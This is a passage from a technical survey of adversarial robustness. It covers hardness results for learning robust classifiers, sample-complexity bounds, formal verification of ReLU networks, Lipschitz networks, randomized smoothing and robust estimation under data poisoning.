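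*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two definitions of error on altered inputs. Under the original-label definition, the classifier must give every altered version of an input the label of the unaltered input. Under the true-label definition, it must give each version its own true label. The definitions agree if no allowed alteration changes the true label, but otherwise they can give very different error rates. Suppose the label records whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and the allowed alterations include flipping one bit. Flipping any bit changes the true label, so a classifier that labels every string correctly has a robust error of 100 per cent under the original-label definition and zero under the true-label one.

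The original-label definition is easier to work with because evaluating it requires only a labelled example and the classifier. The true-label definition depends on the correct labels of altered inputs, which nobody has labelled. Gourdeau and colleagues still prefer the true-label definition, but most other work uses the original-label one.

### Four explanations for adversarial examples

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable to small alterations:

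1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much data.
3. A modest amount of data would be enough, but the computation takes too long.
4. An efficient method exists, and nobody has found it yet.

Tiny changes to a picture rarely fool people, which is evidence that a robust image classifier exists. The theorems that suggest otherwise concern idealised data. One shows that if a smooth function turns normally distributed numbers into images, no classifier can withstand changes above a certain size. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that for real images this size is too large for the limit to matter.

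Robust learning can take more data than ordinary learning. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described two normally distributed classes in d dimensions that a learner can separate after a single example, but learning to withstand a small change to every coordinate takes about √d examples. Bubeck and colleagues show that the number of examples needed can't grow much beyond this if a robust classifier exists. Suppose there are 2^400 candidate classifiers and one of them is perfectly robust. A candidate with a robust error above 1 per cent has less than a 0.99^n chance of withstanding every alteration of n random examples. With 28,000 examples, the chance that any such candidate passes this test is below 2 per cent, so the learner can pick any candidate that passes. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but checking the candidates one by one takes exponential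 time.

The argument extends to infinitely many candidates if a limited number of them can approximate the rest. For example, if each class resembles the output of some neural network with m adjustable weights and ℓ layers, the number of examples needed grows like mℓ, up to logarithmic factors. This growth is polynomial, but a network with 100 million weights and 50 layers would require at least five billion examples, so needing too much data remains a possible explanation in practice.

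### A task built to be hard

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task to show that computation can be the obstacle. They start with two distributions on a line. Each looks like a normal distribution cut into narrow spikes, and the spikes of one fall in the gaps of the other. Both have the same first m moments as a normal distribution, and the gap between neighbouring spikes is about 1/√m.

They then choose k hidden directions in d-dimensional space. Along each of them, inputs from one class follow the first spiky distribution and inputs from the other class follow the second. In all remaining directions, both classes are exactly normal. Earlier lower bounds for corrupted data used a single hidden direction, but using several makes it easier to keep the classes apart. If the gap is 0.2 along each of 100 directions, an attacker has to move an input by about 2 to get it from one class to the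 other.

Someone who knows the hidden directions can therefore classify robustly, and about d examples are enough to find them if computing time is unlimited. But statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, need exponentially many queries, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small.

So far the task is hard with or without an attacker. To make it easy without one, Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Any standard method now learns to classify unaltered inputs perfectly by reading that coordinate. But an attacker who can change inputs by slightly more than ρ can erase the difference, which leaves the learner with the original hard problem.

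They believe the task is hard for every efficient algorithm, because in 2018 the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical-query algorithms but easy for some others involved solving linear equations over finite fields. That argument is a little weaker now, because Jia and Vijayaraghavan's problem of finding points on an unknown line may be another exception.

The alterations in this task are also small compared with the inputs. The robust classifier withstands changes of size just under √log d, while a typical input has length √d. With 10,000 coordinates, these are about 3 and 100, ignoring constants. Bubeck and colleagues left open whether a task whose classes are much farther apart could still be hard.

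### Hardness from cryptography

Later in 2018, the same three researchers and Yin Tat Lee gave a second task, which is hard for all efficient learners if factoring large numbers is hard. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan noticed that the known efficient classifier for this task withstands only a constant number of changed bits. They built tasks without this weakness.

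One construction uses a pseudorandom function, which assigns a bit F(x) to every string x. Anyone with the secret key can compute F quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from coin tosses. Each input consists of a random x followed by F(x) in the first class, or by the opposite bit in the second. An error-correcting code then adds enough redundancy to recover the input after an attacker has changed an eighth of the encoded bits. A single unprotected bit at the front gives the class.

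Without an attacker, a classifier only needs to read the front bit. If an attacker can overwrite that bit, the classifier has to undo the code and compare the last bit with F(x). This is easy with the key, so an efficient robust classifier exists. But a learner that found one could predict F, which is assumed to be impossible. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on them.

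If F is instead a function that no efficient algorithm can compute for typical x, even with a key, then no efficient robust classifier exists. A classifier with unlimited time could decode the input and compute F(x). This version needs no cryptographic assumption, because such functions provably exist.

Gourdeau and colleagues gave a simpler way to turn any hard learning problem into a hard robust one. Their construction repeats each input bit 2k + 1 times, so that a majority vote recovers the original after up to k bits are changed, and then appends the correct label as one extra bit. Their proof works for both definitions of robust error.

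### Would a natural task be this hard?

In all these tasks, part of the input reveals the label, but the attacker can alter that part, and learning to predict the label from the rest is hard. These constructions are proof that robust learning can be intractable even when ordinary learning is easy, but such data wouldn't occur outside a proof. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions, and add that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

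Degwekar and colleagues consider what follows if an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but no efficient learner can find one. After an attacker alters examples from both classes, the classes must still differ clearly, or the robust classifier could not tell them apart. Yet no efficient algorithm with access to examples can tell them apart. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function, provided that samples from them can be generated efficiently. Under some further conditions, the task even yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because we get either an efficient robust learner or new cryptography. They would be very surprised if a natural task such as classifying photographs yielded cryptography, so they suggest, optimistically, that efficient robust learners for natural tasks exist but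 have not yet been found.

This is an argument from surprise, and it has gaps. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem doesn't exclude a natural task that contains one. The theorem also requires a strong form of hardness, as Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge, in which a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. It doesn't cover a task where each classifier has its own weak points and needs its own attacker. Finally, "efficient" covers any polynomial running time, however long, so even if the optimistic reading is correct, the resulting method might be too slow to use.

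### What the true-label definition demands

Gourdeau and colleagues show that under the true-label definition, the data may not contain enough information to learn a robust classifier, however much computation is available. Suppose the label equals either the first or the second bit of the input, and the two bits always match in the data. A learner cannot tell from any number of examples which bit determines the label. But if an attacker changes one of the bits, the two rules disagree, so any classifier has a robust error of at least 50 per cent under one of the rules.

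Gourdeau's thesis includes the result that, without assumptions about the inputs, no non-trivial class of classifiers on strings of bits can be learned robustly from a polynomial number of examples, even if the attacker may change only one bit. A class is trivial if it contains only one classifier, or two that disagree on every input.

A simple distribution helps, but robust learning can still require an impractical number of examples if the attacker can change many features. A monotone conjunction labels an input "yes" when certain features are all present. If all combinations of features are equally likely, a conjunction of 40 features labels about one input in a trillion "yes". A sample of a million examples will almost certainly contain none of these, so a learner can't use it to distinguish this conjunction from one with 40 different features. At least half of all inputs already have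 20 or more of the features that the second conjunction needs, so an attacker who can change 20 features can add the missing ones. The two conjunctions then disagree on the altered input, so any classifier has a robust error of about 25 per cent or more for at least one of them.

An attacker who can change only five features does much less harm. Only about one input in 1.4 million has at least 35 of the 40 features, so always answering no is almost perfectly robust. Shorter conjunctions are not a problem either. One with ten features is true of about one example in a thousand, which is often enough for the learner to identify it exactly. In general, efficient learning is possible if the attacker can change about log n of n features, but not if that number grows faster. The positive result holds for any distribution in which changing one feature alters an input's probability by at most a constant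 factor.

The limit disappears if the learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses. It can start with all features present, remove them one at a time, and check which removals change the label. This identifies the conjunction exactly, so the learner classifies every altered input correctly.

### How many examples the original-label definition needs

Two preprints from August and September 2026 show that under the original-label definition, robust learning needs little more data than ordinary learning in the worst case. Both measure a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in d dimensions, it is d + 1. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that, for any perturbation sets, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than the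 worst case of ordinary learning. The best earlier bound could be exponential in the VC dimension. Their result is compatible with Schmidt's example, which concerns one particular pair of distributions where ordinary learning needs unusually few examples.

It is also compatible with the impossibility result for one changed bit, because it guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the most robust classifier in the class. In the example with two identical bits, an attacker can flip the output of any rule that copies a single bit. Even the best of these rules therefore has a robust error of 100 per cent under the original-label definition, so any learner would meet the guarantee.

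Robust training, the obvious approach, picks the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the training examples. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro showed that it can fail even for a class with VC dimension 1, and that every other method of choosing from that class would fail too. The new methods instead run robust training on many random parts of the sample and combine the resulting classifiers by vote.

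To see why voting helps, suppose that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Robust training then classifies every version of its training examples correctly. If the vote is wrong on a version of an example outside the sample, at least half of the voters are wrong there. If that example is then added to the sample, the voters that are wrong on it must have been trained without it, so one can tell from a voter's mistakes which examples its training left out. A class with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns of mistakes for this to happen with many examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that if one leaves out each example in turn, the vote fails on at most 60 times the VC dimension of them. For halfspaces with 400 coordinates, that is 24,060 examples, so by this bound a robust error of 1 per cent takes a sample of about 2.4 million.

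Their exact algorithm trains on every subset of the sample, which is infeasible for more than a few dozen examples. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows that far fewer training rounds are enough when a perfectly robust classifier exists. The number of rounds is roughly equal to the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. For halfspaces in the same example, this is about 400 rounds, which can run in parallel. For some classes, it is exponential in the VC dimension, or about two million rounds when the VC dimension is 20. Montasser proves that these classes require that many rounds no matter how much data the learner has.

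For classes with a moderate dual VC dimension, then, an efficient algorithm for robust training gives an efficient robust learner.

### When robust training is efficient

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies attackers who may change every coordinate by up to δ. It assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust to such changes.

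For a halfspace, the worst change to an input is easy to calculate. Suppose the weights are 3, −1 and 2, and an input's weighted sum is 4 above the threshold. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most δ = 0.5, they can lower the sum by at most 0.5 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 3, so the classifier withstands every allowed change to this input. Robust training imposes this condition on all the examples, which convex optimisation can do in polynomial time.

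A quadratic classifier also uses products of two coordinates, so the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the changes to the others. Finding the worst combination is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues instead solve a semidefinite program, which is efficient but overestimates what the attacker can do, so their learner finds a classifier that withstands changes of only about δ/√(log n), where n is the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, this is about a third of δ, ignoring constants.

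An efficient learner has to settle for withstanding changes smaller than δ, because for a small enough constant c, it is NP-hard to find a quadratic classifier that withstands changes of δ/(log n)^c. Improving on √(log n) would also mean improving on the best known algorithm for a much-studied optimisation problem. If the classifier must withstand the full δ, an efficient learner can't guarantee even a robust error just below 25 per cent. These results assume that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Fitting a quadratic classifier to correctly labelled data is easy without an attacker, so the difficulty comes from requiring robustness, and it affects a class of classifiers that people use.

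For halfspaces, *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) allows much more general perturbation sets. Efficient robust learning is possible whenever the sets have an efficient separation oracle, which either confirms that a point is in the set or returns a flat boundary separating the point from the set. Even computing the robust error of a given halfspace requires an approximate oracle of this kind. The positive result assumes that some halfspace is perfectly robust. The paper also handles labels that are wrong at random with a fixed probability, for the usual measures of perturbation size. When the wrong labels and the inputs are both arbitrary, robust learning must be intractable, because ordinary learning is already intractable and is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything.

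*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a weaker requirement, that a classifier withstand most alterations instead of all of them. In some high-dimensional settings, such a classifier can be as accurate on unaltered inputs as the best classifier of any kind. This requirement is reasonable for random disturbances such as camera noise, but a deliberate attacker will look for the alterations that still fool the classifier.

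### Attackers with limited time

Robust error includes misclassified versions of an input even if nobody could find them. Cryptography uses a weaker standard, since an attacker with unlimited time could break most encryption. A classifier might likewise be safe if finding its adversarial examples took too long.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, prove that for some tasks a classifier can withstand efficient attackers even though attackers with unlimited computation would defeat it. Their construction starts with any task and a classifier that errs on 2 per cent of unaltered inputs but on 90 per cent of inputs after an attack that changes a limited number of coordinates. It then adds to every input a short digital signature and the key for checking it. The new classifier refuses to answer if the signature is invalid.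 An attacker who alters the input needs a new valid signature, which no efficient algorithm can forge under standard assumptions. Replacing the key doesn't help, because an error-correcting code spreads it over so many coordinates that the attacker can't change enough of them. The error therefore stays near 2 per cent against efficient attackers but is about 90 per cent against unlimited ones, who can find a valid signature by exhaustive search.

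Garg and colleagues also construct a task on which the classifier must always answer. The classifier's error is almost zero against efficient attackers and about 50 per cent against attackers with unlimited computation.

By contrast, an earlier theorem in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an efficient attack when inputs have n independent coordinates and the attacker may change a few of them by any amount. If the classifier's output differs from the true label on a constant fraction of unaltered inputs, however small, the attacker can make it differ on almost all of them by changing about √n coordinates.

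Such errors exist because, when an input's coordinates are independent, most inputs are close to any sizeable set. Suppose the inputs are 10,000 coin tosses and the classifier is wrong whenever there are at least 5,100 heads, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. A typical input has about 5,000 heads, so changing only about 100 tails to heads produces an error. Mathematicians had long known that most inputs are similarly close to every set of that size, even one with no simple description. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that an attacker can find a nearby error in polynomial time, without knowing how the classifier works.

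The two theorems don't conflict, because a signature depends on the rest of the input and so breaks the independence assumption. Photographs satisfy neither set of conditions, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and they don't normally come with a signature made before the attacker could interfere. Garg and colleagues leave open whether limits on the attacker's time could protect an image classifier. They prove that if inputs are easy to generate and efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones, then some problems in NP are hard on average. That would imply that P does not equal NP, so any such protection has to rest on an unproved conjecture.

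## Can the robustness of a trained neural network be proved?

Learning a robust classifier can be intractable. Proving that a trained network is robust is a different problem, in which the network and one input are fixed and the task is to show that no allowed change to that input alters the output.

A successful attack shows that a network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better attack might still succeed. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which they have a proof of robustness. As *LiST* (2026) notes, a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

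### Why exact verification is hard

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If every unit were linear, the problem would reduce to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. A ReLU network is linear once we know for which units z is positive, but 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations.

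In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One way to see why is to write a logic problem as a network. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the statement "a or b or not c" is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one such unit for each statement, plus units that detect inputs other than 0 and 1, can test whether all the statements hold, so finding an input that passes the test solves 3-SAT.

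The problem stays hard for very small networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Each layer can fold that interval, so the output can have exponentially many straight pieces. Even approximation is hard for these networks, because it is NP-hard to distinguish a network whose output reaches 0 from one whose output never falls below 1/2. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves a stronger result for networks that take their own output as the next input. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can approximate the worst output to within a small fixed error, however long it runs.

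These results mean that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm gives the right answer for every ReLU network, but they do not show that any particular network is hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that include 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing programs gave the right answer for all 100 networks.

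Hard cases are difficult to rule out, though. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification remains hard after random changes to the weights. Cryptographic results also show that a network can have weaknesses that no efficient inspection will find.

An efficient verifier can still be sound, meaning that it never certifies a network as robust when it isn't, if it is allowed to answer "unknown" in difficult cases. Its practical value depends on how often it must give that answer.

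### Bounding the output

The method that needs the least computation calculates a range of possible values for every unit, layer by layer. Consider f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) for x between −1 and 1. The true value is always 0, but each term lies between 0 and 1, and the method treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for f(x). In a deep network this excess width accumulates, and the final range can become too wide to prove robustness.

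Linear bounds track how each term depends on x. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x/2. The difference f(x) is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by symmetry at least −1/2, which halves the range. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound, but α = 0 and α = 1 give no improvement over intervals here, so verifiers search for good slopes.

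Branching removes the remaining error. Both terms are 0 if x is at most 0, and both equal x if x is at least 0. The bounds are exact in each case, so the two cases together prove that f(x) = 0. For a larger network, a verifier splits on one unit at a time and drops a branch as soon as the bounds there prove the claim. Each split can double the work, so the method is practical only when most branches can be dropped after few splits.

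α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these techniques on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That success rate of 94 per cent says little about networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose networks and time limits that they thought suitable. Some had also removed problems that simple methods could solve.

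The oldest set of problems concerns 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 units. When researchers first verified them, each problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three programs solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. For two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent of the problems within 100 seconds each.

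The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for a group of database and video-streaming networks, the largest of which has 37 million parameters. But those networks take at most 308 numbers as input, while a small colour picture has 3,072. The competition's two vision transformers for classifying such pictures have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

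Training can make verification easier by penalising loose bounds. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. The best certified accuracy is 66.0 per cent when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and 35.5 per cent when it may change by up to 8.

A wider version of the first network classifies more unaltered pictures correctly, 85.4 per cent instead of 83.5, but its certified accuracy is only 60.3 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the pictures, even with 1,000 seconds for each, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower network. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6 per cent, while the narrower one's is at most 72.6 per cent, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

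### Networks built for easy proofs

Another approach is to restrict the network so that the proof takes almost no computation. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L × r. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the coordinates.

A classifier outputs a list of scores, one for each class, and the highest determines the label. If the output moves by L × r, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 × L × r, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The label therefore cannot change as long as r is below the gap between the top two scores divided by (√2 × L). With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35.

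Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a given network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of twenty layers can double a distance, the bound is about a million, but the true constant can be much smaller because the layers may stretch different directions.

Designers avoid this problem by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. Rotations and reflections qualify because they preserve distances. Replacing a number with its absolute value also qualifies. One ordinary run of the network then yields both the label and its certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the constraint isn't enough by itself. If a network's scores barely differ, its certificates are valid but their radii are close to zero, so training must also widen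 the gaps between scores.

Attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input together, so the effect of a small change grows with the size of the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for processing images.

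Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a network without attention. It mixes information across a picture by shifting some of its internal values sideways or up and down, which preserves distances. They trained versions with up to two billion parameters, far more than in any image classifier that α,β-CROWN handled in the competition results above.

The table gives current certified accuracies. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes, and ImageNet contains larger pictures in 1,000 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

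| Dataset | Method | Allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bounds with branching | 2/255 in every value | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Bounds with branching | 8/255 in every value | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | Bounds with branching | 1/255 in every value | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
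| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, with extra generated training pictures | Distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, with extra generated training pictures | Distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | Lipschitz | Distance 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | Distance 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
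| ImageNet | Lipschitz | Distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The two kinds of limit allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2 steps moves it by a distance of 111/255, about three times the smaller limit of 36/255 for Lipschitz networks. But within that smaller limit, an attacker can change a single value by 36 steps. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, spreading a distance of 36/255 evenly changes each value by less than a tenth of a step.

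### Voting over random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one too complicated to verify. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies to the result of this vote, not to the original classifier.

Suppose the classifier gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability p_A, and every other label has probability at most p_B. An attacker then moves x by a distance r. Of all the regions that the classifier could label A with this initial probability, the one that loses the most is a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. (This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests.)

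Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The boundary of the worst halfspace is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The move brings x closer to it by r, which lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same argument, the probability of any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Label A therefore still wins if

r < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

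For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ is about 2.33 and −2.33, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A move of that length could reduce the probability of A from 99 per cent to 50 per cent, but no further. Brau and colleagues derive the same radius by showing that Φ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier.

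In practice p_A isn't known exactly, so the method estimates it from noisy copies of the input. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, say this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 copies per input. The method then replaces p_A with a lower bound estimated from these copies, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α. If α is 0.1 per cent, up to one certificate in every 1,000 could be false on average. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.5 and the same α, the largest possible radius is about 1.6 with 10,000 copies and 1.9 with 100,000, even if every copy gets the same label.

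The formula doesn't contain the dimension, but the total length of the noise grows with it. On an ImageNet picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16. The classifier must recognise pictures under this much noise to withstand a far smaller deliberate change. One remedy is to run each noisy copy through a separate denoising model before classifying it. The proof still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one classifier.

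Guarantees are harder to obtain when every value can change. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 8 steps moves it by a distance of about 12. To certify that distance at the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 5.2, although the range from black to white is 1. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, σ would have to be about 0.75.

### Errors in the verifier

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and programs contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a test of one published tool for certifying Lipschitz networks. The tool certified a network as robust on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at distance 1.58, although the testers found adversarial examples within that distance. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified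 radius too large.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require programs to output proofs that others can check.

### What counts as a small change

The set of allowed changes is a modelling assumption about the attacker. Researchers favour limits on distance because they are easy to state and compute with, but many harmless changes exceed them. If a sharp edge between black and white runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 picture, moving it sideways by one pixel switches 32 pixels from one colour to the other. A person would hardly notice the shift, but its distance is about 9.8, or 70 times the 36/255 in the table.

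Some of the competition's problems describe physical changes instead. One set involves a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. Three programs solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on everything this generator can produce within a given range. Several programs solved all of these, but the guarantee depends on whether the generator's pictures match the way people slant their digits.

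For some small control systems, a proof can cover every state in a bounded region, so it needs no perturbation set around individual examples. The competition included 12 such problems with two to six inputs, and three programs solved them all. These proofs instead assume a model of how the controlled system moves.

There is no obvious definition of a small change to text. One set of problems uses sentences from two datasets, one about whether a chatbot is human and one about medical advice. Its creators altered characters and words, had a language model rephrase the sentences, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around all versions of a sentence. The task is to determine whether a classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Two programs solved all 1,080 problems, proving that the label stays the same in 418 and finding counterexamples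 in 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

Even with a realistic set of allowed changes, a certificate proves only that the network's label stays the same under those changes. If the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a certificate for that picture guarantees that it will give the same wrong label to every allowed alteration.

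## Do real data have the properties that the theorems assume?

Few researchers have measured these properties directly, and the results are mixed. Pictures of different classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but the simple filter fails on data from neural networks because it has no information about how much the clean data vary in each direction. Some defences also work well on real data that don't meet the assumptions of their theorems.

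### Variance in every direction

The theorems for the filter assume about d/ε² samples, which is 50,000 for 500 coordinates and 10 per cent false points. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested the filter on 500 normally distributed samples, 10 per cent of them false. Its error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

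The true variance was 1 in every direction, but the largest variance measured in a small sample is higher. When the number of coordinates d equals the number of samples n, it is about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4, even in a clean sample. The usual version of the filter stops only when the largest variance falls below about 1.7, so it kept deleting good points until very few remained. Anderson and Phillips replaced this threshold with one that allows for the sample size, and the error fell to 1.07, compared with about 1.05 for the clean points alone.

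The new threshold was not enough on real data. A language model represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT write 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means a branch of study. Four models converted each use of "field" into an embedding of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the mean of the farmland embeddings after branch-of-study embeddings had replaced some of them.

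The filter failed badly with all four models. Even with no false points, it did worse than the plain average. Anderson and Phillips attribute this to the unknown covariance. They had rescaled the data so that the variance averaged 1 across all coordinates, but the variance can still differ from 1 in some directions, so the filter can mistake genuine variation for false points.

Another method, quantum entropy scoring, came very close to the mean of the clean embeddings, even when 45 per cent of the points were false. It scores each point by its distance from the mean along many directions at once, with weights that grow exponentially with the variance in each direction. But its error was much larger without an extra rule that stops the deletions once they exceed twice the expected share of false points. This heuristic limits the damage when the variance assumption is wrong.

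The results were similar for 1,000 embeddings of cat and dog pictures, each with 2,048 coordinates. The filter still performed poorly when there were many more pictures than coordinates, so a shortage of data was not its only problem.

These embedding models are much older and smaller than the leading models of 2026. The false points were ordinary sentences and pictures, and a deliberate attacker might have chosen more damaging ones.

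Heavy tails did less harm than unequal variances in these experiments. In one synthetic test, the clean data came from a distribution with infinite fourth moments but the same variance in every direction. The filter, with its new threshold, was more accurate than the plain average of the clean points, because a few extreme genuine values can distort that average. The filter did worse when the clean data consisted of three separate normal groups and the share of false points was high. Anderson and Phillips suspect that the filter sometimes deleted a whole group.

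### Gradients

For regression and classification, the relevant variance is often that of the gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) trains a model, filters the examples by their gradients and trains again. Its theorem assumes that the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, for all values of the parameters. The average clean gradient at the final model is then at most of order σ√ε, apart from the error of the training method. If the problem is convex, the model is therefore close to the best one.

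The researchers tested the method on two real datasets and added the false points themselves. The errors for drug activity are mean squared errors, and those for spam are the shares of emails the model misclassified under the worst attack they tried.

| Task | False points | Error without false points | Error with Sever | Error with other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting drug activity | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
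| Detecting spam | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

With 3 per cent false emails in the spam data, the worst error rose to 13.5 per cent, because some false emails looked harmless until the method had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4 per cent for the attacks that had caused the increase.

The theorems don't explain these results. They require about d/ε examples for a spam classifier of this type. With 5,116 features (d) and 1 per cent false points (ε), that is about 500,000 examples, but the training set had 4,137. The theorem for regression requires about d⁵/ε² examples, or 10^15 for the drug data, which had 3,084. The experiments also used a simpler version of the method, which removes a fixed share of points in a fixed number of rounds.

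Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the variance of the gradients appeared small enough on their datasets. They add that real data often have large variance in a few directions and small variance in many. They call for measuring such properties, including resilience, across many datasets.

Gradients seem to have heavier tails on some tasks than on others. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) found that the random variation in gradients was close to normally distributed for an image classifier but had heavy tails for the language model BERT. If the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, no finite σ satisfies the theorem's assumption.

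### Genuine data that look false

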